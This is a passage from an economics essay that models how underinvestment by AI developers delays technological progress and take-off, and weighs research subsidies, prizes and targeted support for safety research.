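where *A* is the level of technology and *R* is research spending. Romer's model is the special case in which *λ* is 1 and *φ* is 0. When *φ* is positive, growth can stay constant only if research spending keeps rising fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. If spending grows at rate *n*, this happens when *λn* = *φg*, so long-run growth is *λn*/*φ*.

That result does not depend on the level of spending. If developers cut research to a tenth and then let it grow as fast as before, progress slows at first. But technology is then less advanced than it would have been, so easier discoveries remain, and growth gradually returns to its old rate, though the economy stays permanently behind where it would have been.

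Jones's version fits the history better than Romer's, but so does a second wave of models in which the number of products typically rises with the population. This spreads researchers more thinly, so the share of resources going to research still affects long-run growth. Segerstrom (2000), in *The Long-Run Growth Effects of R&D Subsidies*, analysed such a model and found that subsidising research could raise or lower long-run growth, and that it lowered growth for a wide range of plausible settings. Evidence from American manufacturing is also mixed. *R&D policy and Schumpeterian growth* finds that research tax credits have long-lasting effects on growth, while more generous direct subsidies raise it only in the short run.

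### How long is the delay?

In Jones's model the eventual delay has a simple formula. Let the planner's research spending be *R*₀ × e^(*nt*) after *t* years, and let the market's always be *k* times lower. The market's spending is then

*R*₀ × e^(*nt*) / *k* = *R*₀ × e^(*n*(*t* − ln(*k*)/*n*)),

which is what the planner spent ln(*k*)/*n* years earlier. Once the starting point no longer matters, the market's technology is also ln(*k*)/*n* years behind. For a tenfold shortfall and spending that grows by 20 per cent a year, the delay is 2.303/0.2, or about 11.5 years. The exponents *λ* and *φ* make no difference to it.

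With a research wedge of 10, a developer captures a tenth of the value of its research. Given GATE's crowding exponent of 0.14, it cuts spending by a factor of about 14.5, and the delay is somewhat longer, at 13.4 years.

The exponents do determine how soon the delay appears. If both economies start with the same technology, growing at its long-run rate, the market's lag after *t* years is

*t* − ln[1 + *k*^(−*λ*) × (e^(*λnt*) − 1)] / (*λn*).

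The table applies this formula to a tenfold shortfall, with spending growth of 20 per cent and returns to research (*λ*/*φ*) of 1.25, the value GATE uses for software. The long-run growth rate of technology is 25 per cent a year in every row.

| Fishing-out exponent *φ* | Lag after 5 years | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.112 (*λ* = 0.14) | 1.3 years | 2.5 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 11.5 |
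| 0.32 (*λ* = 0.4) | 2.8 years | 5.0 | 9.2 | 11.2 | 11.5 |
| 0.8 (*λ* = 1) | 4.2 years | 7.5 | 11.2 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

When both exponents are small, the spending cut slows progress only slightly, but the slowdown lasts for decades because being behind makes new discoveries only a little easier. A ten-year simulation with GATE's exponents would show about a fifth of the eventual delay. After ten years, the market's technology would be at 54 per cent of the planner's level, and that share would eventually fall to 6 per cent.

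The delay also depends on how fast spending grows. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. If all of a developer's research spending grew that fast, a permanent tenfold shortfall would cause a delay of only about 20 months. But research spending can't outgrow the rest of the economy for ever. If its growth fell to 3 per cent a year, the same shortfall would eventually cause a delay of 77 years. The delay can therefore lengthen after a boom even if developers remain just as willing to invest.

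### When growth pays for more research

So far research spending has grown at a fixed rate, whatever happens to the economy. In models of automation such as GATE, part of any extra output pays for more research. Suppose that output is proportional to *A* and that a constant share of it goes to research. Jones's equation then becomes

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(1+*b*), with *b* = *λ* − *φ*.

If *b* is positive, growth speeds up without limit, and *A* becomes infinite after

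*T* = 1 / (*b* × *c* × *A*₀^*b*)

years, where *A*₀ is the starting level. Economists call such a point a singularity. Nothing real becomes infinite, but the date is a convenient marker for a take-off in growth.

Underinvestment lowers *c*, and the time to take-off is proportional to 1/*c*. A wedge of 10 with GATE's crowding exponent cuts *c* by 31 per cent, which increases that time by 45 per cent. If *b* is 0.5 and growth starts at 20 per cent a year, take-off comes after 10 years without the wedge and after 14.5 years with it.

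The market economy passes through the same stages as the planner's at 69 per cent of the speed, so after ten years it is where the planner's economy was after 6.9. The loss can therefore look small or enormous depending on the date at which the two are compared. In the first year, their growth rates differ by about 7 percentage points. At the end of the ninth year, the planner's economy is growing at an annual rate of 200 per cent and the market economy at 36 per cent.

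Underinvestment can delay take-off in this equation but can't prevent it, because *b* depends only on how research works and *c* affects only the timing. If *b* is negative, growth eventually slows however much a planner spends.

### What technical limits change

GATE caps how efficient hardware and software can become, so underinvestment affects when each improvement arrives but not the level technology eventually reaches.

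With GATE's starting rate and limit for software, and no fishing-out effect, software becomes 1,000 times as efficient after 18 years if there is no underinvestment. If underinvestment always makes research 31 per cent slower, this takes 26 years. The efficiency gap between the two cases peaks at about 3.5-fold after 16 years and shrinks to about 1.35-fold after 60.

If technology has a limit, underinvestment can also prevent growth from ever passing a given threshold, rather than only delaying it. If an economy starts by growing at 5 per cent a year, *b* is 0.4, and technology can improve 100-fold before progress stops, growth peaks at 5 × 100^0.4, or 32 per cent a year, which counts as explosive. With *c* 31 per cent lower, technology reaches the same limit, but growth peaks at 22 per cent and never becomes explosive.

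Limits may matter even more than the wedge when *b* is small. GATE's default exponents for software differ by only 0.028. If research effort rose in step with software efficiency from the start, the equation would give a singularity after 51 years, but software would improve 10,000-fold within the first 12 years.

### When AI systems do the research

Once AI systems can do AI research, better software adds to research labour without the economy having to grow first. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses an equation of the same form as Jones's, with research labour in place of spending. If an improvement halves the computing power that an AI system needs, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. Research labour is then proportional to *A*, and progress accelerates if *λ* is larger than *φ*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*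 (2025) derives the same condition for a fixed stock of chips. According to that paper, software research may satisfy the condition, but the evidence isn't conclusive.

If chips run the AI systems that do research as well as the experiments, a large part of the spending on computing power that GATE exempts from the research wedge becomes research spending. The wedge then applies to it too, because much of the value of that research goes to rivals and users.

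Computing power may also affect progress more than research spending does in GATE. In Gan's model, quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles the pace of research, which implies a crowding exponent of 0.5. The table shows how long the market would take to reach a take-off that a planner would reach in ten years, if the planner and the developer each devote a constant share of resources to research.

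| Wedge | Exponent 0.14 (GATE) | Exponent 0.5 (Gan) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.17 (OpenRouter sales) | 10.3 years | 11.7 years |
| 2.7 (listed firms, 2013 study) | 11.8 years | 27 years |
| 4.2 (listed firms, data to 2015) | 12.6 years | 42 years |
| 10 | 14.5 years | 100 years |

The largest figures are probably too high. They are based on the assumptions that developers could buy as much computing power as they wanted at a constant price, and that the reward for progress doesn't rise as take-off approaches. If it does rise, developers will devote a larger share to research. Gan's exponent is also assumed rather than measured. The comparison still suggests that GATE's small effect depends heavily on research being hard to speed up with money.

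When chips are scarce, the more important choice may be how to divide them between research and serving customers. A developer that kept the same share of the value of each, even a tenth, would divide its chips as a planner would, but one that kept a smaller share of the value of research would put too few chips into it. Suppose that a planner would put 60 per cent of a laboratory's chips into research, and that an extra chip serving customers is always worth the same. A developer that keeps 60 per cent of the value of serving customers but only 30 per cent of the value of research would put 15 per cent of its chips into research, and progress would be half as fast as under the planner.

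It is unclear whether plentiful AI researchers could make up for a shortage of computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated how far one can replace the other, using data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. The two are good substitutes in its main model, but they can hardly replace each other in an alternative that accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier. If the alternative is right, a laboratory with a tenth of the chips for experiments can do only a tenth of the research, however many automated researchers it runs. Progress then depends on how fast the supply of chips grows, and the delay formula from Jones's model applies again. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts only the chips that run automated researchers, so a shortage of computing power for experiments can't slow progress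 in its model.

Coordination may limit research as well. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard models wrongly let progress speed up without limit as researchers are added. Some experiments can't start until others have finished, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work. Tools for dividing up the work raise this limit, and Trammell distinguishes three outcomes:

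- If the tools improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual explosion occurs.
- If they improve more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, the explosion still occurs but takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain steady growth, automated research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

If a laboratory can usefully employ only 1,000 AI researchers at once, it loses nothing by running 2,000 instead of 10,000. But a shortage of research on coordination tools could be serious, because those tools determine which of the three outcomes occurs. Rivals can also learn from such tools. Trammell gives the example of Anthropic's methods for running teams of AI agents, which show other developers what works.

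Trammell also notes that AI researchers, unlike human ones, will presumably not leave to found a competitor. Developers would then capture more of the value of the research they fund, which would narrow the gap between its private and social returns. Rivals would also lose one of the main ways they now learn from each other, so society could get more research but less use out of each result.

Developers may leave more of their research's value out of their decisions when it speeds up research in other fields. A software developer, for example, earns little from a discovery that helps a drug company do its own research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors that help each other, in an economy where higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research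 and automating 5 per cent of research elsewhere produces a singularity within six years. If underinvestment slowed research in every sector by 31 per cent, the singularity would still arrive within about nine years.

Other models make research less central to growth. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would greatly raise the growth rate by itself. Automating research would speed up the change but might not produce it alone. In that case, underinvestment mainly affects when full automation arrives. Jones and Tonetti expect growth to accelerate very slowly even when most tasks are automated, because the tasks that people still do limit what better machines can add to output. A shortage of research therefore reduces output less.

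### The wrong kind of research or automation

GATE and the equations above treat research as a single quantity that can be too large or too small. Two models from 2026 instead compare what firms would choose in a market with what a planner would choose. Both hold the total amount of research or capital fixed for that comparison, and in both the market can still use it badly.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) studies firms that innovate by combining existing ideas. Each firm chooses how far apart those ideas should be. Distant ideas are harder to combine successfully than closely related ones, but they add more to knowledge and open up more opportunities for later research. A successful firm has a monopoly until the next innovation replaces its product.

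AI makes distant combinations relatively easier, but it also helps competitors, which shortens each monopoly. In the paper's main simulation, firms pursue more distant ideas until AI does about 80 per cent of research tasks, then shift back towards safer ones. When the simulation is set so that distant discoveries help later researchers much more, the shift back begins at 25 per cent. Knowledge growth still speeds up for a while because discoveries are more frequent, but it peaks when AI does about 70 per cent of the tasks.

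A planner would choose more distant combinations than the market does whenever a typical discovery raises the stock of knowledge by less than about 172 per cent, which covers almost any realistic discovery. The opportunities that a discovery opens up benefit society, but they reduce the profit of the firm that made it by helping someone else replace its product sooner. Ordinary knowledge spillovers go unrewarded but do not reduce the innovator's profit.

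In the paper's model, with its main settings and AI doing a quarter of the tasks, firms choose a distance of about 0.16 on the model's scale, while a planner would choose 2.3. Discoveries would come 30 per cent less often under the planner, but each would raise knowledge by 165 per cent instead of 33 per cent, so the same number of research firms would produce 2.4 times as much growth in knowledge. These settings are illustrative, and the formulas become implausible when AI does more than half of the tasks, because the planner's best distance is then infinite. The result that firms choose too short a distance is therefore more credible than the estimated size of the gap.

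*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) finds a similar problem in the choice of what to automate. In the model, doing a task produces data that makes AI better at it later. Everyone can use the data for free, so producers ignore its future value and put their machines where they are most productive today.

A two-task example with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Let productivity in each task be the square root of its data, and let total output be the square root of the product of the two tasks' outputs. One task has 100 units of data and the other has 4. The market gives each task one machine, which maximises this year's output. A planner who moves a tenth of a machine to the task with less data reduces this year's output by 0.5 per cent, but the extra data raises next year's by 0.6 per cent. Data doesn't wear out, so later years benefit too.

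The planner doesn't always favour the task with less data. Let *σ* measure how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and let *η* be the percentage rise in productivity from 1 per cent more data. Farboodi and colleagues make this comparison in a version of the model with two groups of tasks and no human workers. In that version, the market is efficient only if *σ* equals 1/*η*. If *σ* is lower, as it would be under GATE's assumption that tasks are complements, the market at first gives too little capital to tasks with little data. If *σ* is higher, it gives them too much. When the economists added human workers to a simulation of the case with lower *σ*, the economy also automated faster under the planner's choice.

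Farboodi and colleagues separately show that output becomes infinite in finite time once people can save and build more machines. This holds even if tasks are strong complements and extra data has steeply diminishing returns. The result suggests that choosing the wrong tasks would delay explosive growth without preventing it. But the model treats all tasks as alike, so no choice of task can be wrong, and it can't yet be used to estimate how long the delay would be.

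## Which policies would close the gap?

If developers do too little research because they keep only part of its value, a government can pay part of the cost. The right share depends on the research wedge, and the estimates in earlier sections would justify anything from 15 to 90 per cent.

### The subsidy that corrects a wedge

A planner spends on research until the last dollar creates one dollar of value for society. With a wedge of *ξ*, the developer receives only 1/*ξ* of that value. If the state pays a share *z* of research costs, the developer pays 1 − *z* of each dollar and keeps spending until its own return falls to that amount. It therefore stops where the planner would if

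1 − *z* = 1/*ξ*, or *z* = 1 − 1/*ξ*.

The state should pay about 15 per cent of research costs if the wedge is 1.17, as estimated from OpenRouter sales, and 90 per cent if it is 10, the value Epoch AI uses in GATE. The estimates for listed American firms, 2.7 and 4.2, imply shares of 63 and 76 per cent.

Suppose that the value of research rises with the square root of spending and that a planner would spend 100 for a net gain of 100. The table shows how much a mistake would reduce society's net gain.

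| True wedge | No subsidy | State pays 15% | State pays 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.17 | 98 | 100 | −5,600 |
| 10 | 19 | 22 | 100 |

If the true wedge is 1.17, the right subsidy gains society only 2, while a 90 per cent subsidy makes the developer spend 73 times as much as the planner would. The loss is smaller if extra spending achieves less. With GATE's crowding exponent of 0.14, the developer would spend 12 times as much as the planner, and society would lose about 200 when it could have gained 614. A subsidy that is too high can therefore do more harm than one that is too low, which is a reason to raise it gradually.

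### When research costs society more than its price

The formula assumes that a dollar of research costs society one dollar. *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* gives a more general version, *z* = 1 − *c*/*ξ*, where *c* is what a dollar of research costs society. Companies usually charge a markup over the cost of making one more unit, so if research takes workers and equipment away from production, society loses goods worth more than those workers and equipment cost. For the United States in 2015, the paper puts *c* at $1.20. If that figure applied to AI, the formula would give a tax of about 3 per cent instead of a subsidy for a wedge of 1.17, but still a subsidy of 88 per cent for a wedge of 10.

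Innovation also moves workers between companies. Suppose a worker paid 100 produces goods worth 130 at a company with a high markup and 110 at one with a low markup. If the low-markup company innovates and hires the worker away from the other, society loses 20 from the move, but this loss doesn't reduce the innovator's profit. If the high-markup company innovates and does the hiring, society gains 20. The effect can therefore justify a lower subsidy in the first case and a higher one in the second.

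This effect ranges from −0.19 to +0.28 for each dollar of private return between the 10th and 90th percentiles of American public firms, weighted by sales. Adding it to a wedge of 1.17, with *c* back at $1, gives a range from a 2 per cent tax to a 31 per cent subsidy. The paper's main calculation supports a tax on the companies that do 80 per cent of the research when there are no knowledge spillovers. With spillovers, the social return is 6.24 times the private return, and nearly all research by the firms that generate them is worth its full cost. The argument for a subsidy therefore depends mainly on spillovers, which nobody has measured for frontier AI.

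### Do subsidies buy more research?

Most evidence suggests that companies do more research when it costs them less. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026), older studies found that a 1 per cent fall in the cost of research raises spending by about 1 per cent, while recent estimates range from 2 to 4 per cent.

*Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2023) compares similar companies on either side of a changed size limit for generous British tax relief. The relief raised research and patenting for up to seven years, and companies working on related technologies also innovated more. The American Economic Association's *Innovation output* (2023) describes a worry that companies simply relabel existing projects as research. The rise in patenting helps to answer it, because relabelling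 wouldn't produce more patents. But most of the relief's effect came from companies that were short of money.

American tax law became less generous to research in 2022, when companies had to start spreading the deduction for domestic research over several years instead of taking it at once. *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D* (Cowx, Lester and Nessa, 2025) compares the companies the rule affected first, whose accounting years ended in December, with companies whose years ended one to three months earlier. Research spending fell by about 4.5 per cent on average. At the most research-intensive companies it fell by 11.6 per cent, or $18 billion in the first year.

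For the average company in the study, which spent $304 million on research, the delay reduced the value of the deduction from $63.8 million to $53 million. That raised the after-tax cost of research by about 4.5 per cent, so spending fell roughly in proportion. Companies with plenty of money largely maintained their research and cut share buybacks and capital spending instead. If the richest AI developers behave the same way, a subsidy would mostly pay for research they would do anyway.

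### Scarce researchers and chips

Higher research spending doesn't always mean more research. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) pointed out that most research money pays salaries and that the number of scientists grows slowly. American government spending on research therefore raised scientists' pay, especially in fields related to defence. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much such policies increase research may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. A policy that seems to increase research by 10 per cent would then increase it by only about 7 or 8 per cent.

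Higher pay transfers money to researchers rather than wasting resources, but it also raises costs for employers that receive no government support. Postrel's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* quotes an example from Goolsbee in which government projects bid up the pay of electrical engineers, so computer makers have to pay more for their own research.

AI researchers and advanced chips are scarce, so a subsidy for AI research could mostly raise researchers' pay and chip prices. Suppose developers want 2 per cent more researchers and chips for every 1 per cent fall in cost, and the state pays 10 per cent of the bill. If supply were unlimited, research would rise by 20 per cent. But if a 1 per cent rise in price brings only 0.5 per cent more supply, prices rise by about 8 per cent and research by about 4 per cent. Four fifths of the subsidy then goes to researchers and chip suppliers.

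Meta's reported offers of $200 million or more to individual researchers suggest that supply is very tight, at least for the most sought-after people. GATE's default settings also assume that much of any extra research spending goes into higher prices. Over several years, new chip factories and newly trained researchers would make a subsidy more effective. If a 1 per cent rise in price eventually brought 4 per cent more supply, the same 10 per cent subsidy would increase research by about 13 per cent. Governments could also pay for training directly. *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand* (Romer, 2001) discusses whether to support the supply of scientists or companies' demand for them.

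### What governments pay now

The United States has reversed its 2022 change. The U.S. Code's *Domestic research or experimental expenditures* (2025) again lets companies deduct domestic research costs immediately, for tax years beginning after 31 December 2024. Morgan Lewis' *New Section 174A Restores Domestic R&E Deductibility* (2025) notes that software development counts as research. Companies must still spread the cost of foreign research over 15 years.

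American companies can also claim a research tax credit, which the Congressional Research Service estimates is worth 8.2 cents for each extra dollar of qualifying research. The credit covers researchers' wages and rented computer time but generally not equipment, so a developer can claim for chips it rents for experiments but generally not for chips it buys.

A company without enough tax to pay must save its credits for later. Pecoraro, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Present Value of R&D Tax Benefits in the United States*, found that companies used 56 per cent of their credits, by value, in the year they earned them. Young, small companies making losses gained 23 cents in tax benefits for each dollar of research, compared with the 41 cents the average company was entitled to. Both figures include the ordinary deduction, so neither is a subsidy rate in the sense used here.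 A large developer with heavy losses, such as OpenAI in 2025, would face the same delay.

The OECD calculates how much each tax system subsidises an extra unit of research. The table uses its figures for large profitable companies in 2025, from the Tax Foundation's *R&D Tax Incentives Europe* and the OECD's *Government support for business R&D approaches record highs* (2026). The values in the last column come from reversing the subsidy formula.

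| | Tax subsidy | Wedge it would correct |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 7% | 1.08 |
| OECD average | 16% | 1.19 |
| China | 32% | 1.47 |
| Portugal | 39% | 1.64 |

The average OECD subsidy would roughly correct the OpenRouter wedge of 1.17. A wedge of 2.7 would require a subsidy of 63 per cent, far above even Portugal's, the most generous in the OECD.

The Congressional Research Service calculates much lower rates. It estimates that the most efficient credit is 14 per cent if the social return is twice the private return and 21 per cent if it is four times, whereas the formula above gives 50 and 75 per cent. The results differ because the two methods treat the ageing of knowledge differently. In the Congressional Research Service's calculation, a dollar of research must earn 24.23 cents a year, of which 17.45 cents makes up for knowledge going out of date and 6.78 cents is the net return.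 It applies the ratio of two only to the net return, so the company's own return can fall by 3.39 cents, or 14 per cent of the total. But Bloom and colleagues, like Lucking and colleagues, estimated ratios of gross returns, for which a credit of 14 or 21 per cent is too low.

Governments also provide computing power directly. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in 2024 to give academic researchers access to computers and data. Britain opened Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer with about 5,400 AI chips, in 2025. Such programmes help researchers who have no product to sell and could not use a tax credit.

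### Choosing an instrument for each leak

Value escapes from developers to users, to rivals and to later researchers, and policies differ in which of these losses they address.

| Policy | What it does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Patents and trade secrets | Slow down copying by rivals | Fewer people use the result |
| Lower tax on income from patents | Raises the reward for value the developer already captures | Does nothing about value that escapes |
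| Research tax credit | Lowers the cost of research, wherever the value goes | Treats useful and harmful projects alike |
| Prize | Pays for value to users and rivals | The sponsor must describe the result in advance |
| Public research | Pays for work that no company could sell | Officials may choose the wrong projects |
| Payment for open release | Lets everyone use the result at once | The developer gives up its lead, so it needs a larger payment |

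Tax relief on research costs is also a stronger incentive than relief on the resulting income. In the OECD's *Tax incentives for research and development*, relief on costs lowers the return that a project must earn to break even by 2.9 percentage points on average, and relief on income lowers it by 0.4 points. The two calculations use different models, so the comparison is only approximate.

A prize can pay for research without restricting its use. In the earlier example of five developers, a method that cost 12 to discover was worth 1 a month to each developer's users for 60 months. When secrecy gave the inventor an 18-month lead, users gained 228. The inventor spent 12 on the research and the four rivals spent 3 each on rediscovering the method, so society's net gain was 204. A prize of slightly more than 12 for releasing the method immediately would raise the net gain to 288. If all five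 developers spent 12 competing for the prize, the net gain would still be 240, although the prize would have to be larger to attract them all. A public laboratory could also produce a net gain of 288 if it were as efficient as the inventor. But a prize works only if the sponsor knows what to ask for, and Pasteur's discovery about chickens shows how hard that can be in basic research.

A weakness of tax credits is that companies choose the projects and rank them by their own profit. Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde found in French data that general subsidies favour applied research too much over basic research. Public funding for basic research avoids this problem, and the high returns that Fieldhouse and Mertens measured for non-defence research support such funding.

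### Why a general subsidy for AI research is hard to defend

The formulas so far leave out the possibility that faster AI progress harms other people. Suppose the wedge is 2.7 before counting this harm, which would justify a subsidy of 63 per cent. If each dollar of private return also brings $1.70 of expected harm to others, the wedge falls to 1 and the right subsidy is zero. At $2 of harm, the wedge is 0.7 and the formula gives a tax of 43 per cent. People who agree about spillovers may therefore still disagree about whether to subsidise or tax AI research.

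A uniform subsidy can also fail to change which projects developers choose. In the earlier example, a capability project and a safety project each cost 10. The capability project would be worth 12 to the developer and 4 to society, and the safety project would be worth 3 to the developer and 20 to society. A subsidy based on the average wedge of 1.6 would be 37.5 per cent, which lowers the developer's cost to 6.25 per project. The developer then collects 3.75 for the capability project, which it would have done anyway, and still rejects the safety project. A subsidy of just over 70 per cent for the safety project alone would make it worth doing for the developer, for a net gain to society of 10.

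A general subsidy could even reduce safety research. If it raises the pay of AI researchers, as Goolsbee's findings suggest, universities and independent safety organisations will be able to afford fewer of them. A subsidy for safety research alone would draw some researchers away from capability work, which would be a further benefit if competition has already made that work too fast.

Safety methods and reliable tests of AI systems are good candidates for public support because their benefits are widely shared and hard to sell. Publishing this work makes it more useful, whereas publishing a method for building more capable systems could spread dangers as well as benefits.

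It is hard to decide what counts as safety research. Training models on human feedback, for example, made them better behaved but also much easier to sell. If safety work earned a tax credit, developers would have a reason to relabel ordinary product development as safety research. Grants for specified work, with published results that outsiders can check, would be harder to abuse. They would also reach universities and non-profit organisations, which pay little or no corporate tax and so gain little or nothing from a credit.
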